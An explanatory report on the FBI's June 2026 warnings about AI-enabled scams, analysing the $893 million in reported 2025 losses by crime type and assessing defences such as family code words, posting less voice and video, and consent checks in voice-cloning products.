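# The FBI's June 2026 advice on AI scams, and how well it fits the reported losses

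## What the FBI told the public in June 2026

In June 2026, several news sites reported that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was warning Americans about scams that use artificial intelligence (AI). They cited FBI crime statistics showing that people reported losing about $893 million to such scams in 2025. They also relayed four pieces of advice, which this report calls the June guidance. The FBI advised people to use an official channel to check who is contacting them and to distrust anyone who demands immediate payment, especially in cryptocurrency or gift cards. It also advised them to put less of their voice and face online, and to tell their bank and the FBI quickly if someone has cheated them.

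One site, UNILAD Tech, seems to have been wrong when it wrote that the FBI "has issued a PSA" (public service announcement). The FBI alerts found for June 2026 deal with other matters, and the sites were mostly repeating older FBI material, along with some advice from a credit union.

### The complaint center and its alerts

The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, which opened in May 2000. Victims fill in a form on its website. IC3 now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Its analysts review the complaints, sort them by type of crime, look for connections between cases and share what they find with FBI field offices and other police forces.

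IC3 also publishes industry alerts for companies, an annual report with the year's total complaints and losses, and PSAs for everyone else. A PSA usually describes one scheme, lists some precautions and explains how to file a complaint. Each PSA has an alert number that includes its date, so I-120324-PSA came out on 3 December 2024. The number makes it fairly easy to check whether an alert exists, which is worth doing because IC3 warns on its home page that scammers are impersonating it.

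The annual report lists 37 PSAs for 2025, on subjects ranging from stolen checks to North Korean hackers. None has the words "artificial intelligence" in its title. The closest to the topic is a September 2025 notice about an infographic on deepfake scams, which the FBI produced with the American Bankers Association's foundation.

### Cloned voices, deepfakes and false numbers

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. The fraudster gives a program a recording of that person, and the program copies the voice's pitch, accent and rhythm. It can then speak whatever the fraudster types. A few seconds of sound from a social media video are enough, according to Click2Houston's local news story of 2 June, *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress*.

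The story's example is Deborah Del Mastro, who answered a call from a man claiming to have kidnapped her daughter. She heard what sounded like her daughter pleading for help and sent about $5,000, but her daughter was fine. The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026) also covers the case and describes the voice as only "likely" an AI clone. Victims of such calls can rarely find out whether the voice was cloned, so any statistic based on their reports has the same uncertainty.

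A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. The term includes voice clones, though most people use it for faces. The Independent reported that Abigail, a Californian, believed she was exchanging messages with the soap opera actor Steve Burton. She received a video in which a man with Burton's face and voice promised to love her. Her daughter told her the video was AI, but Abigail did not believe it. By the end, she had sent $81,000 and sold her condo.

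Caller ID spoofing makes a call display a number other than the caller's own, and it does not require AI. A fraudster can pick the published number of a bank or a police department, so a careful person who looks the number up will find that it matches. Spoofing is far older than voice cloning, but the two work well together because the displayed number makes the voice more believable.

### From an April statistic to a June warning

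The FBI released its annual report on 6 April 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It was the first edition to count complaints that mention AI, and it gave the subject its own chapter. The chapter describes how criminals use AI, for instance to write an email in the name of a company's chief executive or to keep up thousands of investment pitches at once. It contains no precautions, so readers who wanted advice had to follow the links in a short reading list at the end. The first link led to a PSA on generative AI (AI that produces text, pictures and sound) from December 2024, 16 months before the report. The others led to two alerts from 2025, one on fake kidnappings and one on fraudulent investment clubs, and to the deepfake infographic.

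The bureau gave some advice in April, outside the report. A 7 April story by the television station KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), reported the FBI's suggestion that people pause before handing over money or personal information. The story also pointed to "Take a Beat", an FBI website on common frauds, and urged victims to file a complaint as soon as they could. The Baltimore station WMAR has attributed a fuller version of the slogan to the FBI: slow down, and question any urgent request for money.

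Michael Machtinger, deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview that messages made with AI can look official and legitimate even to trained people. He also urged victims to report, because a report may protect others from the same criminals. These remarks probably date from May, though the June stories present them as new. On 29 May, a reader commenting on *FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report* (Schneier, 2026), a post on a security expert's blog, quoted a remark by Jake Braun of the University of Chicago. The Independent later credited that remark, along with Machtinger's, to the *Journal*.

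The June stories differ in whom they credit. Click2Houston opened its 2 June story by reporting that the FBI "is warning Americans" about voice cloning, but it cited no FBI document and credited "authorities" with the advice to hang up and call the relative back. On 6 June, London time, The Independent kept its sources fairly distinct. It credited the FBI with the advice to pause when someone demands money immediately. It credited the advice to share less online to Navy Federal Credit Union, a lender for military families that had published its own guidance on AI scams earlier in the year. It gave no source for the advice to call a government agency back directly or to notify the bank.

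Two days later the security software company Malwarebytes published its own version. Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026) attributes the advice to check identities to "the FBI and financial institutions", and the other three items to "government agencies and financial institutions". Navy Federal is now one of the unnamed institutions. In the Independent, Judson Dressler of the cyber risk company Resilience had described how fake officials progressed from clumsy phone calls demanding gift cards to something much harder to dismiss. Malwarebytes printed much the same description without Dressler's name, as one of the biggest concerns of the FBI and the financial institutions.

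On 16 June, UNILAD Tech named the FBI itself as the source of the advice to post less, and presented the advice as part of a PSA. Within ten days, a credit union's tip was being reported as a federal announcement. It is impossible to tell from the articles whether each site copied from the one before. Not all the attributions shifted towards the FBI. The Independent had credited the bureau with the advice on urgent demands for money, while Malwarebytes attributed that advice to "government agencies and financial institutions".

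### The alerts the FBI did issue that month

A search for IC3 announcements from June 2026 found three. The FBI issued *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026), alert I-061526, on 15 June. On 18 June it issued *Cyber Criminals Redirecting Users to Fraudulent Websites with Malicious Traffic Distribution Systems* (2026), alert I-061826, about hidden systems that pick out certain visitors to a web page and send them to a false login page or a harmful download. *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), alert I-062626, is a joint alert from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps defend American networks. It describes Russian agents who trick officials, soldiers and journalists into giving up the keys to their message backups.

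None of the three mentions AI. The courier alert has little in common with UNILAD Tech's article and gives no advice about voice recordings or telling a bank, though a mix-up is conceivable because the alert appeared the day before. The next public alert on IC3's home page after 26 June is dated 20 July. Most likely, UNILAD Tech or its source mistook two weeks of press coverage for a new announcement. It may also have had in mind the December 2024 PSA, a general warning about AI fraud that contains most of the advice.

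### The December 2024 announcement

That document is the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024). The bureau argues that generative AI cuts the time and effort a deception takes, so one criminal can reach more people. AI also corrects the mistakes, such as bad grammar, that used to give a fraud away. The bureau adds that making synthetic content is not in itself illegal, but using it for fraud or extortion is.

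The FBI then gives 17 examples, sorted by medium. Five concern text: creating large numbers of fake social media profiles, writing messages faster, translating for foreign criminals, writing text for fake investment websites, and running chatbots that steer visitors towards malicious links. Seven concern images, including forged driver's licenses, pictures of disasters for fake charities, and fabricated pornographic photos for blackmail. Two concern sound. In one, a criminal imitates a relative in a crisis and asks for money or a ransom. In the other, a criminal uses a cloned voice to get into somebody's bank account. The last three concern video, including live video chats with a supposed executive or police officer, and clips meant to prove that an online acquaintance is real. Voice cloning, which dominated some of the June coverage, is thus a small part of what the bureau had described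 18 months earlier, and much of the rest is ordinary text and pictures produced in bulk.

Seven tips follow the examples, and they include most of the June guidance. The table lists each piece of June advice, the sources the news sites named for it, and the earliest FBI text found to contain it.

| June advice | Whom the sites credited | Earliest FBI text found |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity through official channels | Malwarebytes: the FBI and financial institutions. Click2Houston: "authorities". The Independent: nobody | PSA of December 2024 |
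| Distrust urgent demands for payment, above all in cryptocurrency or gift cards | The Independent: the FBI, for urgent demands in general. Malwarebytes: government agencies and financial institutions | For pausing, the "Take a Beat" advice that KTVU reported in April 2026. For gift cards and cryptocurrency, the PSA of December 2024 |
| Limit the voice and video you post | The Independent: Navy Federal Credit Union. Malwarebytes: government agencies and financial institutions. UNILAD Tech: the FBI | PSA of December 2024 |
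| Report quickly to the bank and IC3 | The Independent: Machtinger, for reporting in general. Malwarebytes: government agencies and financial institutions | For IC3, the PSA of December 2024. For the bank, an undated IC3 brochure |

Each date in the last column is the latest that the advice could have first appeared. The FBI has warned about particular frauds for many years, and it published an alert on fake police officers and officials as early as March 2022, so its advice on verifying a caller may well be older than the table shows. UNILAD Tech was right that the FBI tells people to post less, but the bureau gave that advice in 2024.

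### What June left out

The June guidance leaves out the first tip in the December 2024 PSA, which is to agree on a secret word or phrase with your family so that a caller who claims to be a relative can prove it. It also leaves out two of the PSA's tips on spotting fakes, which are to look for flaws such as distorted hands, odd shadows or lagging video, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. Click2Houston told readers to watch for unusual pauses or changes in a loved one's voice, but credited this advice to consumer protection experts.

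There is decent reason to drop the tips on spotting flaws. The FBI wrote in the April report that synthetic content is getting harder to detect, and a list of visual mistakes from 2024 describes that year's software. The secret word is free and works however good the imitation is, as long as the criminal does not know it.

In 2024 the FBI told people not to send money, gift cards, cryptocurrency or other assets to anyone they did not know or had met only online or over the phone, and never to share sensitive information with people they had met only in those ways. The June guidance instead tells people to be suspicious of urgent demands. The older advice covers both a fake kidnapper who demands money within the hour and a scammer who spends weeks on friendly conversation without hurrying anyone. The new advice covers the first but does much less against the second.

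The June advice improved on the December 2024 PSA in one respect, by telling victims to call their bank. The PSA does not tell them to do this, though it does send them to IC3 and list details to include in a report, such as account numbers and the receiving cryptocurrency addresses.

The FBI returned to the subject formally in July with an alert on scammers who pose as IC3, saying that some of them use AI-generated videos. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), dated 17 September, comes closest to what UNILAD Tech had described in June, though it deals only with fake officials. It notes that AI lets scammers appear as officers on video calls. It tells people to verify a caller through publicly available official contact details, never through details that the caller supplies, and to notify their financial institutions at once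 if they have fallen for the scheme. It also replaces the June advice on urgency with a flat rule that no genuine official will phone or text a member of the public to demand payment of any kind.

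## How the $893 million in reported losses breaks down

Investment fraud accounts for about 71 percent of the $893 million that people reported losing to AI-related scams in 2025. In these schemes, a criminal persuades someone to put money into a false or worthless investment, often through a fake trading platform. Romance fraud accounts for about 2 percent and impersonation of government officials for less than 1 percent, although the June stories were mostly about cloned voices and fake officials.

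The figures come from the AI chapter of the FBI's annual report. The chapter covers 22,364 complaints and $893,346,472 in losses, or about $39,900 per complaint. Complainants report their own losses, which IC3's analysts may adjust but do not audit. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime of every kind, with $20.877 billion in reported losses. AI-related complaints accounted for 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of reported losses.

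### Complaints and losses by type of crime

The FBI lists complaints and losses in two separate tables, each ranked from largest to smallest, so readers can easily match a crime with the wrong loss. PIA Western Alliance, an insurance trade group, mistakenly listed the $30,256,592 lost to business email compromise (BEC) as the loss from extortion. In BEC, a false message from a colleague, executive or supplier diverts a company's payment. The table below combines the FBI's two lists and adds the average loss per complaint.

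| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Reported loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632,041,188 | $145,097 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30,256,592 | $224,123 |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19,457,078 | $33,897 |
| Confidence and romance (includes fake relatives) | 626 | $19,041,653 | $30,418 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18,767,964 | $15,588 |
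| Employment | 691 | $12,550,185 | $18,162 |
| Other | 504 | $11,750,591 | $23,315 |
| Phishing and spoofing (messages posing as a company) | 803 | $10,283,732 | $12,807 |
| Copyright and counterfeit goods | 63 | $10,103,789 | $160,378 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7,061,628 | $27,160 |
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance | 54 | $4,486,965 | $83,092 |
| Data breach (computer intrusion, personal devices excluded) | 60 | $4,319,380 | $71,990 |
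| Non-payment and non-delivery | 609 | $3,726,777 | $6,120 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2,940,642 | $1,667 |
| Real estate | 115 | $2,699,085 | $23,470 |
| Credit card and check fraud | 139 | $1,836,105 | $13,209 |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1,643,308 | $3,572 |
| Advance fee (paying up front for little or nothing) | 105 | $1,642,712 | $15,645 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1,445,378 | $1,894 |
| Malware (harmful software) | 42 | $1,248,199 | $29,719 |
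| Botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | 12 | $697,226 | $58,102 |
| Charity | 19 | $531,455 | $27,971 |
| SIM swap (taking over a phone number) | 14 | $13,082 | $934 |
| Threats of violence | 95 | $9,576 | $101 |
| Overpayment | 13 | $4,719 | $363 |
| Ransomware (locking a computer until the owner pays) | 16 | $0 | $0 |
| Under no listed type | 8,868 | $94,787,463 | $10,689 |
| **Total** | **22,364** | **$893,346,472** | **$39,946** |

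The press figures of over $632 million for investment fraud and about $19 million for romance fraud are correct. The row for complaints under no listed type is what remains after subtracting the 26 types from the FBI's totals. It contains two in every five complaints, a surprisingly large share that the FBI does not explain. Under the FBI's rules, each complaint has one crime type, and the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected that type. The report's tables for all internet crime have a similar gap, omitting about 240,000 complaints but only about 3 percent of the losses.

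This means that 71 percent is a minimum for investment fraud. If all the unlisted money belonged there, its share would be 81 percent.

Most of the losses come from complaints that also mention cryptocurrency, but the report gives two figures for them. The AI chapter lists 7,623 complaints and $658.7 million in losses, which is 74 percent of all AI-related losses. The cryptocurrency chapter lists 8,712 complaints and $741.6 million, which is 83 percent. The lower figure may leave out the same complaints that are missing from the list of types.

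The average AI-related complaint involves almost twice the loss of the average IC3 complaint, which is $20,699. The mix of crimes explains nearly all of the difference. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19 percent of AI-related complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for complaints in general.

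AI-related complaints have higher average losses than complaints overall in some types of crime, and lower ones in others. The average loss is $145,097 for AI-related investment complaints, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. For business email compromise, it is $224,123 compared with $123,005. But AI-related romance complaints average about $30,400, less than the $40,100 for all romance complaints. Tech support complaints that mention AI also have a lower average loss.

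Some of these averages are based on few complaints. Copyright and counterfeit goods has only 63, so one or two large cases could account for most of its $10 million in losses. The averages also include people who lost nothing. Money is a poor measure of the harm some of these crimes do. Extortion is the second most common type in the AI tables but only fourteenth by loss, and someone blackmailed with a fabricated sexual picture may suffer badly without paying anything.

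### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 calls this label a descriptor, a tag for the tool or medium of a crime, and uses it only for tracking. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and attach such details. The FBI does not describe any test of whether the criminal used AI, or say whether a person or a keyword search finds the references.

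Much therefore depends on whether the victim mentions AI. The complaint form that IC3 was using in June 2026 has no visible question about it. The form asks about payments and the suspect, and gives victims 3,500 characters to describe what happened. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a Justice Department guide to the form, tells victims that payment details and the scammer's contact information matter most, and that a long account of the scam "narrative" is not helpful. This is probably good advice for tracing money, but a victim who follows it may well leave out signs of AI, such as an odd-looking video call.

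Many victims could not mention AI even if the form asked, because they could not tell it had been used. A message from a chatbot looks like one from a person, and a cloned voice on a bad phone line sounds like a frightened relative. Abigail, who thought she was in touch with a soap opera actor, rejected her daughter's warning that his video was made with AI. A complaint from the daughter would presumably have counted as AI-related, but one from Abigail might not have, depending on what she believed when she filed it.

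Read literally, the definition also covers complaints where AI is only the subject of the scam. A complaint about a fake trading platform that advertises an AI trading robot would count, even if a person wrote every message and the robot never existed. Because so much of the money was lost to investment fraud, such complaints could affect the total considerably, but the FBI publishes nothing that would help estimate by how much.

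The FBI's wording varies. Its tables use the cautious heading "AI References", while its text describes romance scams with a "likely AI-nexus" and BEC scams "involving AI". By June, The Independent was describing the whole sum as money stolen "in scams that incorporated AI". An accurate label for the sum would be "losses in complaints that mention AI".

### Why the total could be too low or too high

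The total may be too low, most obviously because victims may not recognize that a scam used AI. Overall investment scam losses of more than $8 billion do not prove, as the FBI claims, that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. Reports that did not mention AI account for about $8.0 billion of those losses, and that figure would be the same if the criminals in those cases had used no AI.

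Better evidence comes from Operation Level Up, in which the FBI contacts people it believes are victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. It notified 3,780 of them in 2025, and 78 percent did not know they were being scammed. Such people are unlikely to have noticed any use of AI, and they have no reason to file a complaint.

Other victims know they were scammed but keep it quiet. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary program Frontline, describes a widower named Simon who lost $800,000 to a woman he met online. He tried to report it, but he is too ashamed to tell most of his family and would not let the reporters use his full name. The same article cites a poll in which three in ten Americans said they had lost money or information to scams. That would be tens of millions of people, while IC3 has received a little over 10 million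 complaints since 2000.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to account for unreported losses. It multiplies every IC3 loss by 7.1, because about 14 percent of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey had reported the crime to law enforcement. This turns $893 million into $6.3 billion. The multiplier is rough, because the survey predates today's voice clones and chatbots and measured the share of victims who report, not the share of money lost that gets reported. If people with large losses report more often, 7.1 is too high. But some of the 14 percent will have reported only to local police, which would make 7.1 too low for IC3. The federation also mentions studies with reporting rates of 4 or 5 percent, which would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25.

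The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own fraud reports, estimates that actual fraud losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion, according to Fortune. That is roughly sixteen times what people reported to the agency that year. Applying the same ratio to the $893 million in reported AI losses would give about $14 billion. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of more than two, so neither deserves much confidence.

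The total could also be too high. Victims may suspect AI where there was none, particularly after a year of news stories about voice cloning, and because it is less humiliating to have been fooled by a perfect machine imitation than by a stranger with a good script. The AI total also includes a complaint's whole loss, however small a part AI played. A victim who lost $500,000 over six months adds all of it to the total, even if the scammer used AI only for a profile picture.

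The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, perhaps several times higher, though nobody has measured it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity news site, calls the reported total "a floor, not a ceiling", and Malwarebytes suggested that it may be the tip of the iceberg. It is not strictly a floor, because some of the complaints in it may have had nothing to do with AI. But the possible undercount is much larger than the possible overcount. If half the AI-related losses were wrongly labeled, the total would fall by about $450 million, while if AI played a part in just a quarter of the other investment losses, it would rise by $2 billion.

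The same uncertainty will make next year's figure hard to interpret. Only one year has been counted, so there is no trend yet. The Independent quoted Jake Braun of the University of Chicago predicting that the number of AI complaints will never again be this low. He is probably right, but the number could rise simply because more victims think to mention AI.

### The ages of victims

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints (14 percent) and reported $352,496,231 in losses (39 percent of the total). They lost an average of about $112,000 per complaint, nearly three times the age group's $38,500 average across all internet crime. Children 17 and under filed 355 complaints and lost $126,391, or $356 per complaint. The remaining 18,866 complaints, with losses of about $541 million, came from adults under 60 and people who did not give their age, which is optional on the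 form.

The June coverage put more emphasis on young people. The Independent reported that the FBI had received 31,000 complaints from people under 20, up 74 percent from 2024, and described teenagers as a prime target. The numbers are right, but they cover all internet crime, although the article was about AI scams. Of the 31,254 complaints, 13,110 concerned extortion. The FBI also counted 11,316 reports from this age group of sextortion, which is blackmail over sexual images. Fewer than 3 percent of complaints from children 17 and under mentioned AI.

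The data therefore give little reason to link the rise to AI, though frightened teenagers may not mention that a picture is fake. The losses are also growing quickly from a low base. People under 20 reported losing $67.1 million to internet crime in 2025, up 198 percent from the previous year by the Consumer Federation of America's calculation.

### The cases in the news

The Independent began its June article with Deborah Del Mastro, the mother who paid the fake kidnapper, and a 93-year-old Ohio woman who lost $1.5 million to fake FBI agents. Wccftech, a technology site, used the same two examples. Malwarebytes listed romance scams, kidnapping and extortion calls, fake influencers and government impersonation as the schemes that AI has strengthened, and left out investment fraud. The Independent gave investment fraud little more than a sentence, about invented influencers who promote fake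 businesses.

Neither case fits the statistic very well. Del Mastro's call apparently came in 2026, so her $5,400 is not part of the 2025 losses. The Ohio woman put her savings into cryptocurrency machines because the fake agents told her criminals were after her assets. The Independent does not mention AI when describing how they persuaded her, although it blames deepfakes and voice cloning in a photo caption in the same article.

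Cases of this kind account for a small share of the losses. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million, though it is unclear whether that covers only complaints that mention AI. A fake kidnapping might also be counted as extortion. But even combined, AI-related losses to confidence and romance fraud, extortion and government impersonation come to $29 million, or about 3 percent of the $893 million. The average AI-related investment complaint involves about 27 times the amount involved in the call to Del Mastro.

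The types overlap, however. Cryptocurrency scammers often find their victims through dating apps, and because each complaint has only one type, a false romance that ends on a false trading platform may be counted as investment fraud. Criminals also use cloned voices and faces in investment fraud, to fake endorsements from celebrities or chief executives. The FBI sorts losses by crime, not by technique, so its figures don't show how much of the $632 million began with a convincing fake and how much with ordinary typed messages.

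## Preparing in advance: family code words and posting less voice and video

Most of the FBI's advice applies when a scammer makes contact. Two measures help only if people take them earlier: agreeing on a code word with relatives, and putting less of their voice and face online. Both mainly defend against a caller who sounds like someone the victim loves.

The June guidance left out code words, but the FBI had recommended them at least three times before. In December 2024 it advised people to "create a secret word or phrase with your family to verify their identity". *Deepfake Media Scams* (ABA Foundation, 2025), an infographic the FBI produced with the American Bankers Association's foundation, includes the tip to "create codewords or phrases with loved ones to confirm identities". In a December 2025 alert on fake kidnappings, the FBI recommended a word that "only you or your loved ones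 know". None of these tips explains how to choose the word or when to ask for it.

### Choosing and using a code word

A good code word is easy to remember and hard to guess. Nacha's *Payments and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide from the body that sets the rules for electronic transfers between American banks, warns against obvious choices such as a pet's name. Streets, schools and birthdays are also poor choices, because a scammer who has found a voice sample on someone's social media has probably seen those too. Two unrelated words, such as "walnut ferry", would work.

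Families should agree on the word face to face, because a scammer who takes over a relative's account can look up a word the family chose in a chat there. Fourteen percent of Americans have had a scammer take over and use one of their social media accounts, according to Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, a survey of 4,682 adults.

Everyone a scammer might imitate or call needs to know the code word, which usually includes both grandparents and teenagers. No one else should know it, since each extra person could accidentally reveal it.

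Nacha advises asking for the code word when a relative or friend seems to be in trouble and is pressing for money. It also makes sense to ask when the caller wants secrecy or a login code, and to do the same with text messages and video calls. The person receiving the call should never say the word first or hint at it.

Scammers have excuses ready for a voice that sounds odd or a question they can't answer. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), Senate subcommittee testimony by the head of technology policy at Consumer Reports, quotes seven people's accounts of such calls. One caller claimed to be a grandson with a broken nose. In another call, an "officer" took the phone from a sobbing daughter and would not answer the parent's questions. Any reply other than the code word should count as a wrong answer. The next step is to hang up and either call the relative's usual number or ask another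 family member, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

### How code words fail

A code word is most likely to fail because a frightened person never asks for it. Jennifer DeStefano, who got a call from someone claiming to have kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter, wrote in Senate testimony that when a loved one calls in despair, people more than likely never stop to check who it is. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her testimony. Some callers also give the person no chance to ask. Deborah Del Mastro heard only a few words in her daughter's voice before the supposed kidnapper cut it off and ordered her not to speak.

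Practice might help. Nacha recommends it, mainly so that people don't forget the code word. The website Stay Safe Online offers a simulated scam call in which an AI voice may cry or yell.

There seems to be no good survey of how many American families have a code word, and no test of whether people remember to use it under pressure. The closest evidence is Brookman's seven accounts, none of which mentions a code word. In three of them, the person discovered the scam another way. A grandfather reasoned that he would have heard from his grandchild's mother. A parent checked the daughter's location on a phone app and saw that she was at home. A New York woman noticed that the caller said "Gramma", when her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth". The nickname worked as an unplanned code word, and she did not have to remember to ask for it. All three found the voice convincing but saw through the story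 or the wording, though people who write to a consumer organization are not a representative sample.

A genuine relative may also forget the word, particularly after an accident. This does little harm if the family calls back when the word is missing rather than taking it as proof of fraud.

A leak is worse, because a scammer who knows the word is more convincing than one who doesn't. Once someone has said the word on the phone, anyone within earshot knows it, so the family should replace it. The anoni.net article describes a blogger's alternative, which uses the six-digit codes that authenticator apps generate for signing in to websites. Every relative scans the same QR code, which gives each phone the same secret key. The phones combine the key with the current time to compute the same six digits, which change every 30 seconds. On a call, each person reads out half of the code to prove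 who they are, and an eavesdropper can't use the code once it changes.

This solves the problem of overhearing but adds others. Everyone has to install the app, which may be too difficult for the grandparents these calls often target. A relative who really has been robbed may be calling from a borrowed phone without it. A spoken word is probably the better choice for most families, though with either method a correct answer proves only that the caller knows the secret.

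The biggest gap is that a family code word can't verify a stranger. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a June poll, found that the most common attempts concern package deliveries and banks, loans or credit cards. Bank employees, investment advisers and people met on dating apps have no reason to know a family's word. A password proposed by the stranger doesn't help either, and some scammers propose one for the couriers who collect their victims' cash.

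### How a voice clone is made

A few seconds of audio can be enough to clone a voice because the cloning program has already learned how people speak from recordings of many other voices. It reduces the new sample to a set of numbers describing what is particular to that voice, then generates speech that fits those numbers.

Another kind of program changes the scammer's speech into the cloned voice as the scammer talks, which makes a live conversation possible. In letters to voice-cloning companies in April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited research by the security company NCC Group, which found in September 2025 that people with "even limited technical and financial means" could get these live tools.

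Estimates of how much audio a voice clone needs range from three to about 15 seconds. The security software company McAfee produced a clone with an "85% match" from a three-second clip (Arshad, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, 2026). The article does not explain how McAfee measured the match, and McAfee sells protection against scams. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre says a convincing clone needs around ten seconds (NCSC, *Week 31*, 2026), while Stay Safe Online says 15 seconds or less. The cloning service Speechify accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds.

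These figures differ partly because the shortest clip a program will accept may be too short to fool a relative. Longer and cleaner recordings usually produce better clones. But a scammer who needs only a few sobbed words over a phone line does not need a very good clone, and research that Hassan cites found people poorly equipped to detect clones. Almost any birthday video of someone talking is long enough by all of these estimates.

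### What posting less can achieve

In 2024, the FBI advised people to post less, make their social media accounts private and accept only followers they know. The reason, according to the ABA Foundation, is that criminals can use photos, voice clips and videos to train deepfake models.

Posting less voice and video mostly protects other people. A scammer who clones a student's voice calls the student's parents or grandparents, so a grandmother who has never posted anything isn't protected by her own caution if her grandchildren post every day. The whole family has to cooperate, and the relatives who would have to cut back most are often not the ones who would lose money.

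Scammers can also take samples from voicemail greetings. Nacha points out that an outgoing message is long enough to serve as a sample, and *Generative AI is fueling sophisticated impersonation scams*, a guide on the consumer website Fraud.org, suggests doing without a custom greeting. This is easy, since the phone company's standard greeting works just as well. Recordings that other people publish are harder to control. The Swiss center expects companies that publish videos of their employees to be among the main targets of fake calls from the boss.

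Many people also worry about silent calls from unknown numbers, where nobody speaks. The Swiss center knows of no case in which scammers cloned a voice from a brief "hello" and used it in a scam. It thinks most silent calls are automated checks to see whether a number is active. It has heard of scammers calling to collect voice samples, mainly in attacks on companies, but they had to keep the person talking. That takes too long for mass scams, and material already on social media is easier to get.

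Nobody seems to have measured how much a person gains by deleting old posts. For someone with years of public recordings, the benefit is probably small. Deleting 95 percent of the videos may still leave the ten seconds of speech a scammer needs, and copies may survive on a friend's account or an employer's website. Someone with only two or three public clips has a better chance of removing them all. Deletion may also help against scammers who browse for easy targets, but not if they have already saved a sample.

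Making an account private may do more good, because it also hides details that make a scammer's story believable, such as who is related to whom and who is traveling this week. One person Brookman quoted had worked in law enforcement and intelligence for more than 60 years but fell for someone posing as a nephew who "knew family details".

Even a family with no recordings online can get one of these calls. Scammers were calling people about fake accidents and arrests before voice cloning existed. The Swiss center often hears from people who are convinced they heard their own child. It considers it just as possible that stress made them believe they recognized the voice as that the voice was cloned.

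### Safeguards in voice-cloning products

If a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, it is fair to ask why so much of the burden of preventing it falls on the people who speak. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to copy an employee's voice from publicly available audio and easily succeeded with four of the products (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo). These companies only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required users to speak a particular phrase first.

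NBC Miami reported that the researchers easily got around Resemble AI's check, which left Descript as the only one of the six companies with a somewhat effective safeguard. A custom clone cost $5 from ElevenLabs and $1 from Resemble AI, and was free from the others. Four of the companies asked for only a name or an email address to open an account.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, collect credit card details so investigators can trace a fake to a customer, and mark synthetic audio so software can recognize it. It also recommended that their products block phrases common in scams.

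In August 2025, Consumer Reports delivered a petition signed by more than 75,000 people to the FTC (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). FTC rules prohibit impersonating a business or a government official, but not a private person. The signers asked the agency to resume work on a rule that would close this gap, and to use its existing powers to investigate voice-cloning companies that facilitate scams. The proposed rule would also make companies liable if they know, or have reason to know, that people will use their products for such impersonation.

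At least one product seems to have improved little since. In July 2026, law students at UCLA tested Speechify for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the FTC and state attorneys general. By their account, the service still relied on a checkbox. It now asked users to read a script aloud, but did not check that the recording matched it. It also produced every scam message they describe trying, including one from a weeping grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. These are allegations by an advocacy group, but they match what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier.

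The companies are much better placed to act than the public. A family would have to keep track of every recording of every member, whereas a company can apply one consent check to all its customers. Better checks would stop some criminals who lack the skill or patience to run cloning software themselves. They would not end voice cloning, because anyone with a decent computer can run free software that no company supervises.

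### Which frauds the two measures reach

A code word works against someone who poses as a relative or close friend. Scams using fake relatives in distress account for so little of the $893 million that even perfect use of code words would hardly change the total. But code words also work against impersonation without AI, such as a typed message from "Mom's new number." About a third of the adults in Consumer Reports' survey had encountered a scammer who pretended to be someone they knew, for instance by text, email or voicemail. Companies could adapt the idea to business email compromise by requiring an agreed phrase before anyone changes a supplier's bank details.

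Posting less can prevent fewer losses than a code word, because it helps only when the scammer needs a sample of someone's voice or video. Arshad cites a Gallup survey in which 12 percent of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, though victims may have missed some. Neither measure does much to prevent investment fraud, which accounted for most of the money lost. The victim is usually dealing with a stranger, so a family code word doesn't help, and if the scam uses a celebrity's face, the footage is public whatever the victim posts.

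Blackmailers can turn an ordinary photograph into a fabricated sexual one, so a private account with no unknown followers probably protects a teenager better against blackmail than against voice cloning.

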